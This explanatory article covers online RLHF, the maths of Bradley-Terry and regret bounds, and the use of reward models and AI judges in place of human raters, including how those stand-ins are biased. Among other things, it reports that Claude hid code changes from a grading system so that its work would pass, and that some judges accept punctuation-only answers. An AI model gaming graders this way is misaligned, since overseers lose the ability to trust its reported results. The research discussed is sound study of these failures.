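# Reward models and AI judges in place of human raters in online RLHF

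## How online RLHF collects comparisons, and who answers them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of its answers. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks and assigns a numerical score to any answer. Further training shifts the language model toward high-scoring answers. OpenAI used RLHF for ChatGPT, Anthropic for the first Claude models, and Meta for Llama 2.

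Online RLHF collects comparisons throughout training, so raters judge the language model's current answers as well as its early ones. In most published experiments, an existing reward model or a language model prompted to act as a judge replaces the human raters. These experiments measure how well a training method learns the stand-in's preferences. How far the results apply to people depends on where the stand-in and people disagree, and on whether training steers the language model toward answers on which they disagree.

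### The loop

The loop has a standard form, which Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, set out and Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, turned into a recipe for open-source developers. Each round runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from a fixed collection.
2. For each prompt, draw two responses from the current language model or from variants of it.
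3. Ask the labeller which of the two is better and record the answer.
4. Add the new comparisons to all the earlier ones and refit the reward model.
5. Update the language model so that it scores well under the refitted reward model, and start again.

Round sizes vary widely. Dong and colleagues ran three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used batches of 64 prompts and updated both models after every batch. Their full set of 200,000 training prompts makes 3,125 rounds.

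Offline RLHF collects all its comparisons before training begins. During training, the language model moves toward answers unlike any in that fixed set, and the reward model has little evidence for judging them. Dong and colleagues give the example of early Claude training, where answers were on average more than e^25 (about 70 billion) times as probable under the trained model as under the starting model.

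The two responses in a comparison can come from different versions of a model or different sampling settings. For Claude, Anthropic paired versions of the model from different stages of training. For Llama 2, Meta varied the sampling temperature, which sets how random the output is. Both methods make the two responses differ more, which makes the label more informative. Exploration means choosing responses for how informative their labels will be, as well as for how good they look now.

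### From picks to rewards

RLHF relies on comparisons because people find it easier to choose between two options than to give accurate absolute ratings. Some projects do collect ratings. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) notes that labellers for Nvidia's HelpSteer score each response on five attributes, including helpfulness and correctness. A rating gives the learning algorithm a noisy measurement of the reward, while a comparison indicates only which of two rewards was probably larger.

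The theory calls whatever answers the comparisons a preference oracle. Given a prompt x and two responses a and b, the oracle returns "a is better" with some probability P(a beats b | x), and "b is better" otherwise. The answer is random because raters differ from one another, and one rater may choose differently on another day. To get from these probabilities to a score for each response, nearly all of the work adopts the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

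P(a beats b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(x, a) is the reward of response a to prompt x, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If a has reward 0.8 and b has reward 0.3, the difference is 0.5. σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so the oracle picks a in about 62 of 100 comparisons. Equal rewards give 50 in 100, and a difference of 2 gives 88. Fitting a reward model means searching for the scores that make the recorded picks most probable.

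The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes no probability, so comparisons can't reveal the absolute level of the rewards. Their scale does affect the probabilities. Xiong and colleagues restrict rewards to between 0 and 1, so no response can have more than a 73% chance of beating another. Restricting the range makes proofs easier, but raters can be far closer to unanimous than that.

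Bradley-Terry also rules out circular preferences, in which people favour a over b, b over c, and c over a. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, therefore also study a more general model, which requires only that the probabilities of "a beats b" and "b beats a" sum to one. Dong and colleagues concede that Bradley-Terry may miss part of what people prefer, but they keep it as a useful approximation because it connects comparisons to a reward that training can maximize.

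### The objective and its optimum

A language model, for these purposes, is a policy π: a rule that assigns a probability π(a | x) to every possible response a to a prompt x. The reference policy π_0 is the language model before RLHF. Training does not simply maximize reward. It maximizes

J(π) = E[r(x, a)] − η · KL(π, π_0).

The first term is the average reward, over prompts from the collection and responses from π. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π_0. It is the average of log(π(a | x) / π_0(a | x)) over the responses that π produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours responses that π_0 rarely gave. The KL coefficient η sets the size of the penalty for moving away, so a small η means strong optimization. Xiong and colleagues illustrate why the penalty is needed with the example of a safety reward, where a model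 that maximized the reward without restraint would tend to refuse every question.

One policy maximizes J, and it has an exact formula:

π⋆(a | x) = π_0(a | x) · exp(r(x, a) / η) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. In words, take the reference policy and multiply the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Return to the responses with rewards 0.8 and 0.3, and suppose that π_0 gives each of them probability one half. With η = 1 the optimal policy gives the better one with probability 0.62. With η = 0.1, the coefficient in *RLHF Workflow*, the same difference of 0.5 becomes a factor of e^5, about 148, and the probability rises to 0.993. As η approaches zero the policy puts everything on the response with the highest reward, whatever π_0 was like.

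For real text, nobody can compute Z(x) because it sums over every possible response, so training algorithms approximate π⋆. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind the early ChatGPT and Claude models, generates responses, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the policy by reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) solves the formula for the reward, which gives r(x, a) = η log(π⋆(a | x) / π_0(a | x)) + η log Z(x). The Z terms cancel in the Bradley-Terry difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the picks can train the policy directly, and the policy contains the fitted reward.

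Notation for the KL penalty differs between papers, which can mislead readers who compare them. Both Wang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues write the penalty as KL divided by η, so a large η in their results means strong optimization.

### Regret

Regret measures what the learning itself costs. If π_t is the policy in round t, then after T rounds the regret is

Regret(T) = [J(π⋆) − J(π_1)] + [J(π⋆) − J(π_2)] + … + [J(π⋆) − J(π_T)].

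Each bracket is the value lost in one round by using the current policy instead of the best one. In the example with η = 0.1, J is about 0.73 for the optimal policy and 0.55 for the reference policy, so a learner that never moved from π_0 would lose 0.18 in every round and 18 over a hundred rounds. If the regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average loss per round shrinks toward zero, which theorists take as proof of learning. Wang and colleagues use this definition for Bradley-Terry feedback, but each round has two policies, one for each response, and only the first counts toward the regret. The learner can therefore draw an unpromising second response for its label without adding to the regret.

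J contains a reward function, and the best policy π⋆ depends on that function, so a statement about regret has no meaning until we specify whose reward it uses.

### Three reward functions

An experiment with a stand-in for human raters involves three rewards. The human reward, r_H, describes what the target raters prefer, and nobody observes it directly. The stand-in oracle labels the fresh comparisons, and its choices imply a second reward, r_L. The learner fits the third, the reward model r̂, to the labels it has collected. Stand-in regret is regret computed with r_L, and human regret is the same sum computed with r_H and the policy that is best under r_H.

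In 2023 Dubois, Li and colleagues, in *AlpacaFarm*, kept the three clearly apart. They postulated an unobserved human reward, wrote prompts that made commercial language models imitate crowd workers, and trained a "surrogate" reward model on the picks. Their comparisons came in one batch and not in a loop, but the same roles recur in online experiments:

| Experiment | Source of the human preferences | Stand-in oracle | Fitted reward model |
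|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk | 13 simulated annotators, made from prompted language models | A classifier trained on the picks |
| Dong and colleagues | Raters behind a mixture of open datasets | A reward model built on Llama 3 8B | Inside the policy, through DPO |
| Asghari and colleagues | Raters whose feedback trained the stand-in | A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro | A reward model built on Gemma 9B |

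A model that replaces human raters can be further removed from human judgment than the table suggests. Dong and colleagues trained theirs partly on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preferences come from a language model.

These differences are easy to miss because papers use the same words for different things. Many papers use "proxy" for the fitted reward model, which approximates whatever labelled the data, while others use it for the stand-in, which approximates people. Dong and colleagues use the second sense in their formal definition, which calls the preference oracle "a proxy of a real-world human rater". Their next definition gives the oracle a "ground-truth reward function". In theory papers that phrase suggests r_H, but when a reward model answers the queries, it refers to r_L. Studies of overoptimization, in which further training raises the measured reward while the reward it stands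 for stalls or falls, also use the term "gold reward model" for a stand-in that the experimenters treat as the truth when checking the fitted model.

The gap between the fitted reward and the human one has two parts:

r̂ − r_H = (r̂ − r_L) + (r_L − r_H).

The first part is estimation error, which shrinks as relevant labels accumulate. The second is the stand-in's bias, which does not shrink with more of its labels. Suppose people prefer answer a to answer b 60% of the time, but the stand-in prefers a only 45% of the time. An estimate of the stand-in's preference will typically be off by about five percentage points after 100 of its labels, and by half a point after 10,000. By then the estimate is very close to 45%, which is still 15 points below the figure for people and wrongly implies that they prefer b.

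### Why a model took the raters' place

Dong and colleagues used a reward model in place of human raters mainly to save money. Ideally, they write, the labels would come from a representative group of people, but online human feedback is "usually infeasible for open-source communities with limited resources". They therefore trained a reward model on existing datasets. They were encouraged by earlier experiments in which language models improved on labels from such a model, even when it had been trained only on the original offline data. Dong and colleagues conjecture that a model that judges responses usually generalizes better than one that writes them. If so, a reward model can give useful labels on responses that the policy could not reliably have produced by itself.

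The most recent price comparison, *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), puts a human-labelled pair at about $1.30 and a synthetic pair at $0.010 for general helpfulness or $0.019 for summarization. The human pair is therefore roughly 130 or 67 times as expensive. The synthetic price covers writing the conversation as well as judging it, with 32 votes from the judge on each pair. The human price is a rougher estimate, because it divides the $60,000 that an Anthropic project reported in 2022 by the number of samples, and it covers only the workers' pay. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a wider range, from $1 to more than $10 for a human label and less than a cent for a model's. He also describes human labels as noisy but low in bias, and synthetic ones as the reverse.

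In 2023, Dubois and colleagues paid crowd workers about $3,000 to label 10,000 pairs, or $300 per thousand, while their simulated annotators cost $6 per thousand. The ratio of human to model cost has grown since then, mostly because the newer estimate assumes a higher price for human labels, not because model labels became cheaper.

Every online training run needs its own labels, so labeling costs grow with the number of runs. At the prices of Banerjee and colleagues, labeling one pass through the 200,000 prompts of Asghari and colleagues would cost $260,000 with people and about $2,000 with a model, and a study that compares several algorithms needs several passes. Human feedback is also slower. Dubois and colleagues estimated that a cycle of experiments takes days with human feedback and hours with simulated feedback, and a training loop of 3,125 rounds has to wait for labels in every round.

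Developers can also ask a reward model for far more labels than they would ask of people. In the practical version of their loop, Dong and colleagues generated 16 responses to each prompt, had the reward model score them, and kept the best and the worst as a pair, instead of asking the oracle to pick between two responses. Over three rounds, the reward model scored 960,000 responses, a job that no open-source group would give to people. This method also removes the randomness from the labels, because the response with the higher score always wins. Asghari and colleagues kept the randomness by having their simulator turn two scores into a Bradley-Terry probability and then draw the pick at random.

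To compare the value of human and synthetic data, Banerjee and colleagues spent equal sums on each to train three small open models on fixed datasets. Up to $1,000, synthetic data matched or beat every human source on helpfulness. This is unsurprising, since $1,000 buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones. At $13,000, human data beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but for none on summarization. A language model scored all the results, which may have favored training data labelled by another language model.

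### Who labels now

People labelled the early online rounds. Anthropic, for Claude, and Meta, for Llama 2, repeatedly had human raters compare responses from intermediate versions of their models, then trained on the results. Developers began using model labels soon after. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a reward model on both kinds in 2022, using human labels for helpfulness and a language model's labels for harmlessness.

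Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states that the exact balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown. Anthropic's documents show that both kinds of feedback are in use. The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that Anthropic engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data for reinforcement learning, reactions that users send with feedback buttons, and synthetic data from language models, some of them unreleased, but it does not break down the preference data by labeller. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models asked for more detail, and its *Anthropic Transparency Report* records that the company named internal teams and outside vendors as sources of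 human data and withheld the rest as proprietary, including the purpose of its synthetic data.

Anthropic describes the aim of post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text, as behaviour in line with a written constitution. A developer with such a document can ask a rater or a judge model which answer fits it better, not just which one they prefer. Automated systems also grade some work during training, and Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that in some training exercises Claude hid code changes from the system grading it so that its work would pass.

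In published research, part of the human work has shifted from labels to rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good response to a given prompt should meet. A judge model checks a response against each criterion, and the combined score serves as the reward. *Autorubric* (2026) used a Gemini model as judge and 402 prompts, with an average of 7.44 expert-curated yes-or-no criteria per prompt. Judging cost about $12 for 50 training steps, each with 32 prompts and eight responses per prompt, or less than a tenth of a cent per response.

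The expense is then in writing the criteria. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the cost of expert-written medical rubrics prohibitive and has the model being trained research and write its own. *Rubricon* (2026) also generates rubrics automatically, and uses them to train a small Qwen model on medical questions, with another Gemini model as the checker. In these designs, the judge's score is itself the training reward. This avoids the estimation error of fitting a reward model but keeps all of the judge's bias.

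## What the stand-ins are and how they differ from human raters

In published experiments, the stand-in for human raters is usually a scalar reward model, a pairwise preference model, or a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a judge.

### From a pair to a label

A scalar reward model scores one response at a time. Dong and colleagues built theirs from Llama 3 8B. They replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, then trained the model on recorded choices between responses so that the preferred ones would score higher. To label a pair, the model scores each response, and the logistic function σ (the sigmoid) turns the difference between the scores into the probability that one response is preferred to the other.

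A pairwise preference model reads both responses together, marked A and B, and predicts which letter comes next. If it gives the letter A a probability of 0.54 and the letter B 0.36, A wins with probability 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6. The model doesn't have to give each response a single score, so it can represent circular preferences. But comparing every pair of 16 responses takes 120 readings, while a scalar model can rank them in 16. Dong and colleagues trained both kinds and chose the scalar model for their online loop, partly because it needs fewer readings.

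A prompted judge is a language model that receives the two responses with written instructions, sometimes including a rubric. It needs no training on preferences. Most judges write a verdict, but experimenters can also read the probabilities of the two verdicts, as Xu, Ruis and colleagues did with two OpenAI models in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025).

In 2024 Dong and colleagues compared the three kinds on RewardBench, a test in which each prompt has a better and a worse response. All three versions started from the same Llama 3 8B model. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each version chose the better response:

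| Version | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 93.6 | 44.3 | 71.3 | 73.5 |
| Scalar reward model | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| Pairwise preference model | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 |

The prompted judge scored below chance on Chat-Hard's adversarial prompts. Newer and larger judges have closed most of the gap with trained reward models (see the 2026 scores below).

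### Sampling the label or taking the likelier answer

A stand-in that assigns a 62% chance to response a beating response b can produce a label in two ways. It can draw the label at random with that probability, so that a wins about 62% of the time, or it can pick the more likely winner, so that a wins every time.

Random labels carry more information about the size of the reward difference than deterministic labels do. If response a wins 62% of the draws, the Bradley-Terry formula implies a difference of about 0.5. With deterministic labels, a wins every time whether the difference is 0.01 or 5. A reward model trained on that pair alone would keep pushing the two scores apart, because only an infinite difference makes a win certain under the formula. In practice, a cap on rewards or evidence from other pairs stops this.

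Dong and colleagues assume random draws in their theory but take the likelier answer in practice, while Asghari and colleagues draw at random.

The choice also changes how far the labels are from human ones. In the earlier example, people prefer a 60% of the time and the stand-in prefers it 45% of the time. Random draws preserve that gap of 15 percentage points, while taking the likelier answer gives b every time and widens the gap to 60 points. If people prefer a 95% of the time and the stand-in 55%, taking the likelier answer narrows the gap from 40 points to 5. But if people prefer a 60% of the time and the stand-in 55%, it widens the gap from 5 points to 40. Taking the likelier answer therefore brings the labels closer to human ones only when people strongly prefer one answer and the stand-in prefers the same answer much less strongly. When people and the stand-in prefer different answers,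 the gap always grows.

### Why simulated raters fit the theory

Most theory of online RLHF assumes that a single fixed reward function generates every label through the Bradley-Terry formula, with an independent random draw each time. A scalar reward model with randomly drawn labels meets these assumptions exactly, even if its scores are poor. Its weights stay frozen, so a response gets the same score in every round. Its preferences can't be circular, because each response has a single score. A random-number generator supplies the noise, so no label affects another. All the labels come from one model, so there is no disagreement between labellers.

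Human raters break these assumptions even when each rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses a, b, c, another third b, c, a, and the rest c, a, b. Then two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts a 50% split on every pair, although the true split is 67 to 33.

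Human raters also sometimes decline to choose, whereas a Bradley-Terry simulator always picks a winner. In *RSI Arena* (2026), visitors compared anonymous chatbot answers and could vote for a tie or for "both are bad". Those two options received 288 (22%) of the 1,291 votes left after filtering. In *BrowserArena* (2025), which collected human comparisons of AI agents at work on websites, different raters made the same choice 57.6% of the time, or 83% when ties were excluded. Human errors are also not independent, because a rater who misreads the instructions repeats the mistake on every pair.

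Prompted judges violate the assumptions too. Xu and colleagues had judges compare answers from three models at a time and measured the share of prompts on which the preferences were circular or otherwise inconsistent. The share was 4% to 8.5% for GPT-4-Turbo, and highest when the three models were of similar quality. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was 21% to 23%. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews later studies and also finds that such inconsistency is common and worse in weaker judges. A judge's preferences may also be inconsistent across formats. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that rate one answer higher when they score the two separately but prefer the other in a direct comparison.

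This makes simulated experiments easier than real ones. The learner fits a Bradley-Terry model to labels that came from a Bradley-Terry model, so it already has the correct form and only has to find the right scores. With human labels, some error would remain even with unlimited data, because no scores reproduce the choices exactly.

The simulator used by Asghari and colleagues is much larger than the 9-billion-parameter models they train, so its choices are more complex than anything those models could produce. They argue that this makes the results more likely to carry over to people. A large simulator does make the reward function harder to learn, but its labels still come from one fixed reward, with independent noise and no disagreement between raters.

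### How often stand-ins agree with people

The best-known scores for reward models measure how well a model picks out correct responses, not how often it agrees with human votes. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The best model averaged 84.1%, with scores ranging from 66.3% on following precise instructions to 98.4% on telling relevant answers from off-topic ones. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reported 81.1% for Qwen3.5-27B as a plainly prompted judge, and 85.0% when the judge had a written evaluation procedure, with checklists and checking tools to use as needed.

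For most of these prompts, Malik and colleagues used checking programs, language models and their own inspection to determine which response was correct. They chose this approach because they consider preferences too subjective a target. A high score therefore shows that a model can spot errors, but it is weaker evidence that the model shares people's taste when both answers are acceptable.

Agreement with actual votes is lower. In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested two reward models on votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbot answers. One was an in-house model trained on more than five million human preference pairs, and the other was the public Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The test used only pairs with a clear human winner, so random guessing would score 50%.

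| Type of prompt | Pairs | In-house model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday questions | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

With so few pairs, each figure could be off by roughly five to eight points, though the contrast is still large. The public model scores 78% on RewardBench 2 but predicts the human winner on everyday questions little better than chance. Many open-source experiments use public reward models like this one as their oracle.

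Prompted judges also vary widely in how often they agree with human raters. On the PandaLM test set, which contains human annotations of paired answers, Yang and colleagues measured 64.8% agreement for DeepSeek-V3 and 72.8% for Qwen2.5-72B. Their own judge, which has only 8 billion parameters but was trained for the task, reached 76.8%.

These numbers should be compared with how often human raters agree, because people disagree too. In *TASTE* (2026), panels of five raters compared AI-generated graphic designs, and a randomly chosen rater agreed with the panel's majority 74% of the time. A model that predicts the majority's choice on those pairs with 74% accuracy therefore does as well as a typical panel member.

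On some questions, AI judges agree with people almost as much as people agree with one another, but on others they agree much less. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tested whether a chatbot's response broke a specific rule, the judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five judges with three people on questions about culture. For the quality of the answers, agreement between judges and people was 88% as high as agreement among people. For two more subjective criteria, it was only 58% and 66% as high, with the same judges and people.

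Newer models do better on at least one specialized task. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human experts scored 0.72 with one another. GPT-5.4 scored 0.48 against the experts' majority vote, and the later GPT-5.5 scored 0.59.

### Systematic errors

Reward models tend to give longer responses higher scores. In a 2024 study, Dong and colleagues sampled several responses to each of 2,000 prompts and measured the correlation between length and reward. It averaged 0.19 for UltraRM-13B, an earlier public reward model, and 0.06 for their own. They suggest that their model's correlation was lower partly because some of its training data included preferred responses that were shorter than the rejected ones. The correlation alone doesn't prove a bias, since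 longer answers are sometimes better, but even a small correlation can affect the policies trained on the scores.

A judge that reads two responses together may favour the first or the second because of its position. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results. Xu and colleagues found that, for stronger judges, this reduced position bias more than choosing an order at random, with reductions of 17% to 44%. A scalar reward model avoids the problem because it scores each response separately.

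**Style.** *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes RM-Bench as a test of whether a reward model rewards substance over polish, which it checks by varying small errors and the presentation of the responses. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces scores for many reward models at three difficulty levels. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scored 88.9% on the easy level and 42.1% on the hard one, below the 50% expected from guessing. The newer Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 86.5% on the hard level, so better training can remove much of this error. The public model that did poorly on Arena votes scored 70.1%.

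**Related models.** AI judges tend to favour their own writing and that of models trained on it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller "student" models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students.

The preference leakage score measures how far a judge raises the win rate of its own student. If one judge gives its student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the first judge's figure is 20% above their 50% average. The score is the average of this excess for the two judges. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero, at −0.1% and 1.7%, so the effect depends on the pair of judges. The effect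 was stronger on subjective questions. The score compares judges only with each other, so it can't be used to tell which judge is closer to human raters.

This bias matters for online RLHF because stand-ins and policies are often derived from the same models. A judge may reward a policy for sounding like the judge's own model family, which human raters have no reason to value.

Some AI judges accept responses that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked judges whether a response matched a reference answer, then submitted ten responses that contained no solution. GPT-4o accepted punctuation-only responses up to 35% of the time. On one of the five test sets, Llama 3 70B accepted the ten responses 66% of the time on average, GPT-4o 10%, and OpenAI's o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 less than 1%. Two judges trained by the researchers on examples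 of such failures accepted almost none. All these judges gave yes-or-no grades, so the rates don't carry over directly to comparisons, where an empty response would have to beat a real one.

### Noise, bias and the hurried rater

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, give a definition that separates bias from noise. For a given pair z, let q(z) be the probability that the judge prefers the first response, and p(z) the probability that a member of the target human population does. The judge's discrepancy is

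δ(z) = q(z) − p(z).

This is the stand-in's bias on a single pair. The noise is the random scatter of individual labels around q(z). Averaging many labels reduces the noise but not the bias.

A discrepancy is most harmful when it correlates with a feature of the responses. If δ tends to be positive whenever the first response is longer, the fitted reward model learns to reward length. Discrepancies with opposite signs on similar pairs can cancel out. Du and colleagues show that this balance can be lost when the learning algorithm selects a different mix of pairs, so a judge that looks well calibrated on a reference set may not stay calibrated.

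Asking a judge the same question repeatedly measures its noise but not its bias. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an earlier study of two small judges whose verdicts were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel. Agreement rates mix noise and bias. A stand-in that matches 74% of individual human votes might always choose the majority's answer while people split 74 to 26 on every pair, or it might be wrong on 26% of the pairs while people are unanimous. Collecting several human votes on each pair would distinguish the two cases.

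Human labels are noisy enough that a consistent judge can sometimes label better. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) argues this from earlier studies, mainly a 2023 experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which GPT-4 matched the consensus of human raters more often than individual raters did. The paper concludes that well-prompted judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with one another, even in subjective domains. The results on cultural questions in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* contradict that conclusion for some subjective criteria.

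A judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, without having better judgement, by being more consistent. When people split 74 to 26, two randomly chosen raters agree 62% of the time (0.74² + 0.26²). A judge that always picks the majority's answer agrees with a random rater 74% of the time.

A judge's consistency is valuable when human votes are scarce. Suppose 60% of people prefer response a, and a judge always estimates 70%, an error of 10 points. An estimate from a single human vote can only be 0% or 100%, and its typical error is 49 points. The typical error is about 15 points with ten votes, equals the judge's 10 with 24, and is about 5 with 100. Online RLHF usually collects one label per pair, so on any single pair the judge's estimate would be much closer than the estimate from a human vote.

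Noise in human labels, however, averages out when a reward model learns from thousands of related pairs. A judge's bias toward length or polish recurs across pairs, so it remains in the fitted reward. The advantage of a consistent judge should therefore be greatest in small datasets and shrink as human labels accumulate. The equal-budget comparison by Banerjee and colleagues fits this pattern on helpfulness but not on summarization.

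## What a regret guarantee against a stand-in says about people

Several online RLHF algorithms have proofs that their regret grows slowly. These proofs use the same reward function to generate the labels and to define regret. When a reward model or a judge supplies the labels, that function is the stand-in's reward r_L, so the proof bounds only stand-in regret. Human regret can still grow by a fixed amount in every round, however well the algorithm learns. That amount follows from the definitions of J and regret.

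### The published bounds

In the formulas below, η always multiplies the KL penalty, whichever convention the original paper uses.

Xiong and colleagues assume that the reward is linear: d known features describe each prompt and response, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. The weights are unknown, but their overall size is at most B. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula. In each round, the algorithm fits the weights to all the labels so far and draws the first response from the policy that is optimal for the fitted reward. It draws the second from a policy that differs from the first where the data are least informative, among the policies that could still be optimal. With high probability (at least 1 − 2δ for a chosen δ), and up to constants and further logarithms,

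Regret(T) ≤ (d/γ) · √(T · log(T/δ)), with γ = 1 / (2 + e^B + e^(−B)).

The number γ is the slope of the logistic curve at a reward difference of B. Where the curve is flat, one response wins nearly every comparison, so a label gives little information about the exact reward difference. The factor 1/γ is about 5 for B = 1 and about 150 for B = 5. The regret grows like √T, so the average regret per round shrinks like 1/√T. In a version with large batches, the algorithm comes within ε of the best possible J after about d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

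Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, improved √T to a logarithm. They assume that the true reward lies between 0 and 1 and is one of N candidate functions. Their algorithm adds a bonus to the fitted reward of responses that the data cover poorly, a strategy known as optimism. Up to a constant,

Regret(T) ≤ (1/η) · D · log(N·T/δ).

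D is the eluder dimension, which measures how wrong a learner's predictions can be on new responses after it has fitted the earlier ones. For linear rewards, it is roughly the number of features times a logarithm of T. The theorem assumes the labeller gives a noisy rating of one response, not a comparison of two. Zhao and colleagues remark that known techniques extend it to comparisons.

The rate is faster because the proof bounds each round's regret using the square of the error in the fitted reward, while earlier proofs used the error itself. The KL penalty makes J curve around its maximum, so a policy based on slightly wrong rewards loses only about the square of the error, divided by η. Suppose the error shrinks like 1/√t, as the error of an average does. Over 10,000 rounds, the errors add up to about 199, and their squares, 1/t, add up to about 10.

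Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, showed that the bonus is unnecessary. Their algorithm draws the first response from the policy that is optimal for the fitted reward and the second from the reference policy π_0. Labels are Bradley-Terry comparisons, and the true reward is again one of N candidates between 0 and 1. Up to a constant,

Regret(T) ≤ e^(1/η) · D · log(N·T/δ).

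Greedy sampling works because the KL penalty keeps every candidate policy close to π_0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy for any reward function gives each response at least e^(−1/η) times its probability under π_0. The learner therefore never stops sampling a response that π_0 can produce, and it eventually corrects scores that are mistakenly low. Wu and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for preferences that no reward function can represent, such as circular ones. For these preferences, the best policy is the equilibrium of a game between two policies, each scored on how often its responses beat the other's.

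| Result | Labels | Second response | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Comparisons, linear reward | Chosen for uncertainty | (d/γ) · √(T · log(T/δ)) |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | Noisy ratings | None | (1/η) · D · log(N·T/δ) |
| Wu and colleagues | Comparisons | Drawn from π_0 | e^(1/η) · D · log(N·T/δ) |

The dependence on η matters in practice. At η = 0.1, the value Xiong and colleagues used in their experiments, 1/η is 10 and e^(1/η) is about 22,000. Regret can't exceed 2 per round when rewards lie between 0 and 1. If D were 10 and the logarithm 20, the greedy bound would fall below that maximum only after about two million comparisons, ignoring constants. Wu and colleagues also ran simulations with six possible responses, in which greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than optimism. But they set η to 1, where e^(1/η) is less than 3, so they didn't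 test the case where the bound is weak.

Some algorithms can actually incur this exponential regret, so it is not just a weakness of the proof. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) constructed a problem with three responses, whose rewards are 1, 0 and 0. They showed that VPO, an earlier optimistic algorithm, can keep comparing the two bad responses with each other and never learn that the other one is better. With a probability of at least 16%, its regret is at least 0.5 in every round after the first for e^(R/η)/2 rounds, where R is the largest reward the algorithm allows for. With R = 1 and η = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. Li and Yan also cite values of η around 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Their own algorithm compares responses from two successive policies and avoids the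 exponential factor. Its regret grows like T^((η+1)/(η+2)), or about T^0.52 at η = 0.1, but they prove this only for a single prompt with a fixed list of responses.

In *Sharp Analysis*, Zhao and colleagues proved that for small ε and η below 1/4, some problems require any algorithm to use at least about log N/(ηε) or log N/ε² comparisons, whichever is smaller, to come within ε of the optimum. They also gave a two-stage algorithm that needs about 1/(ηε) comparisons when π_0 covers the possible responses well.

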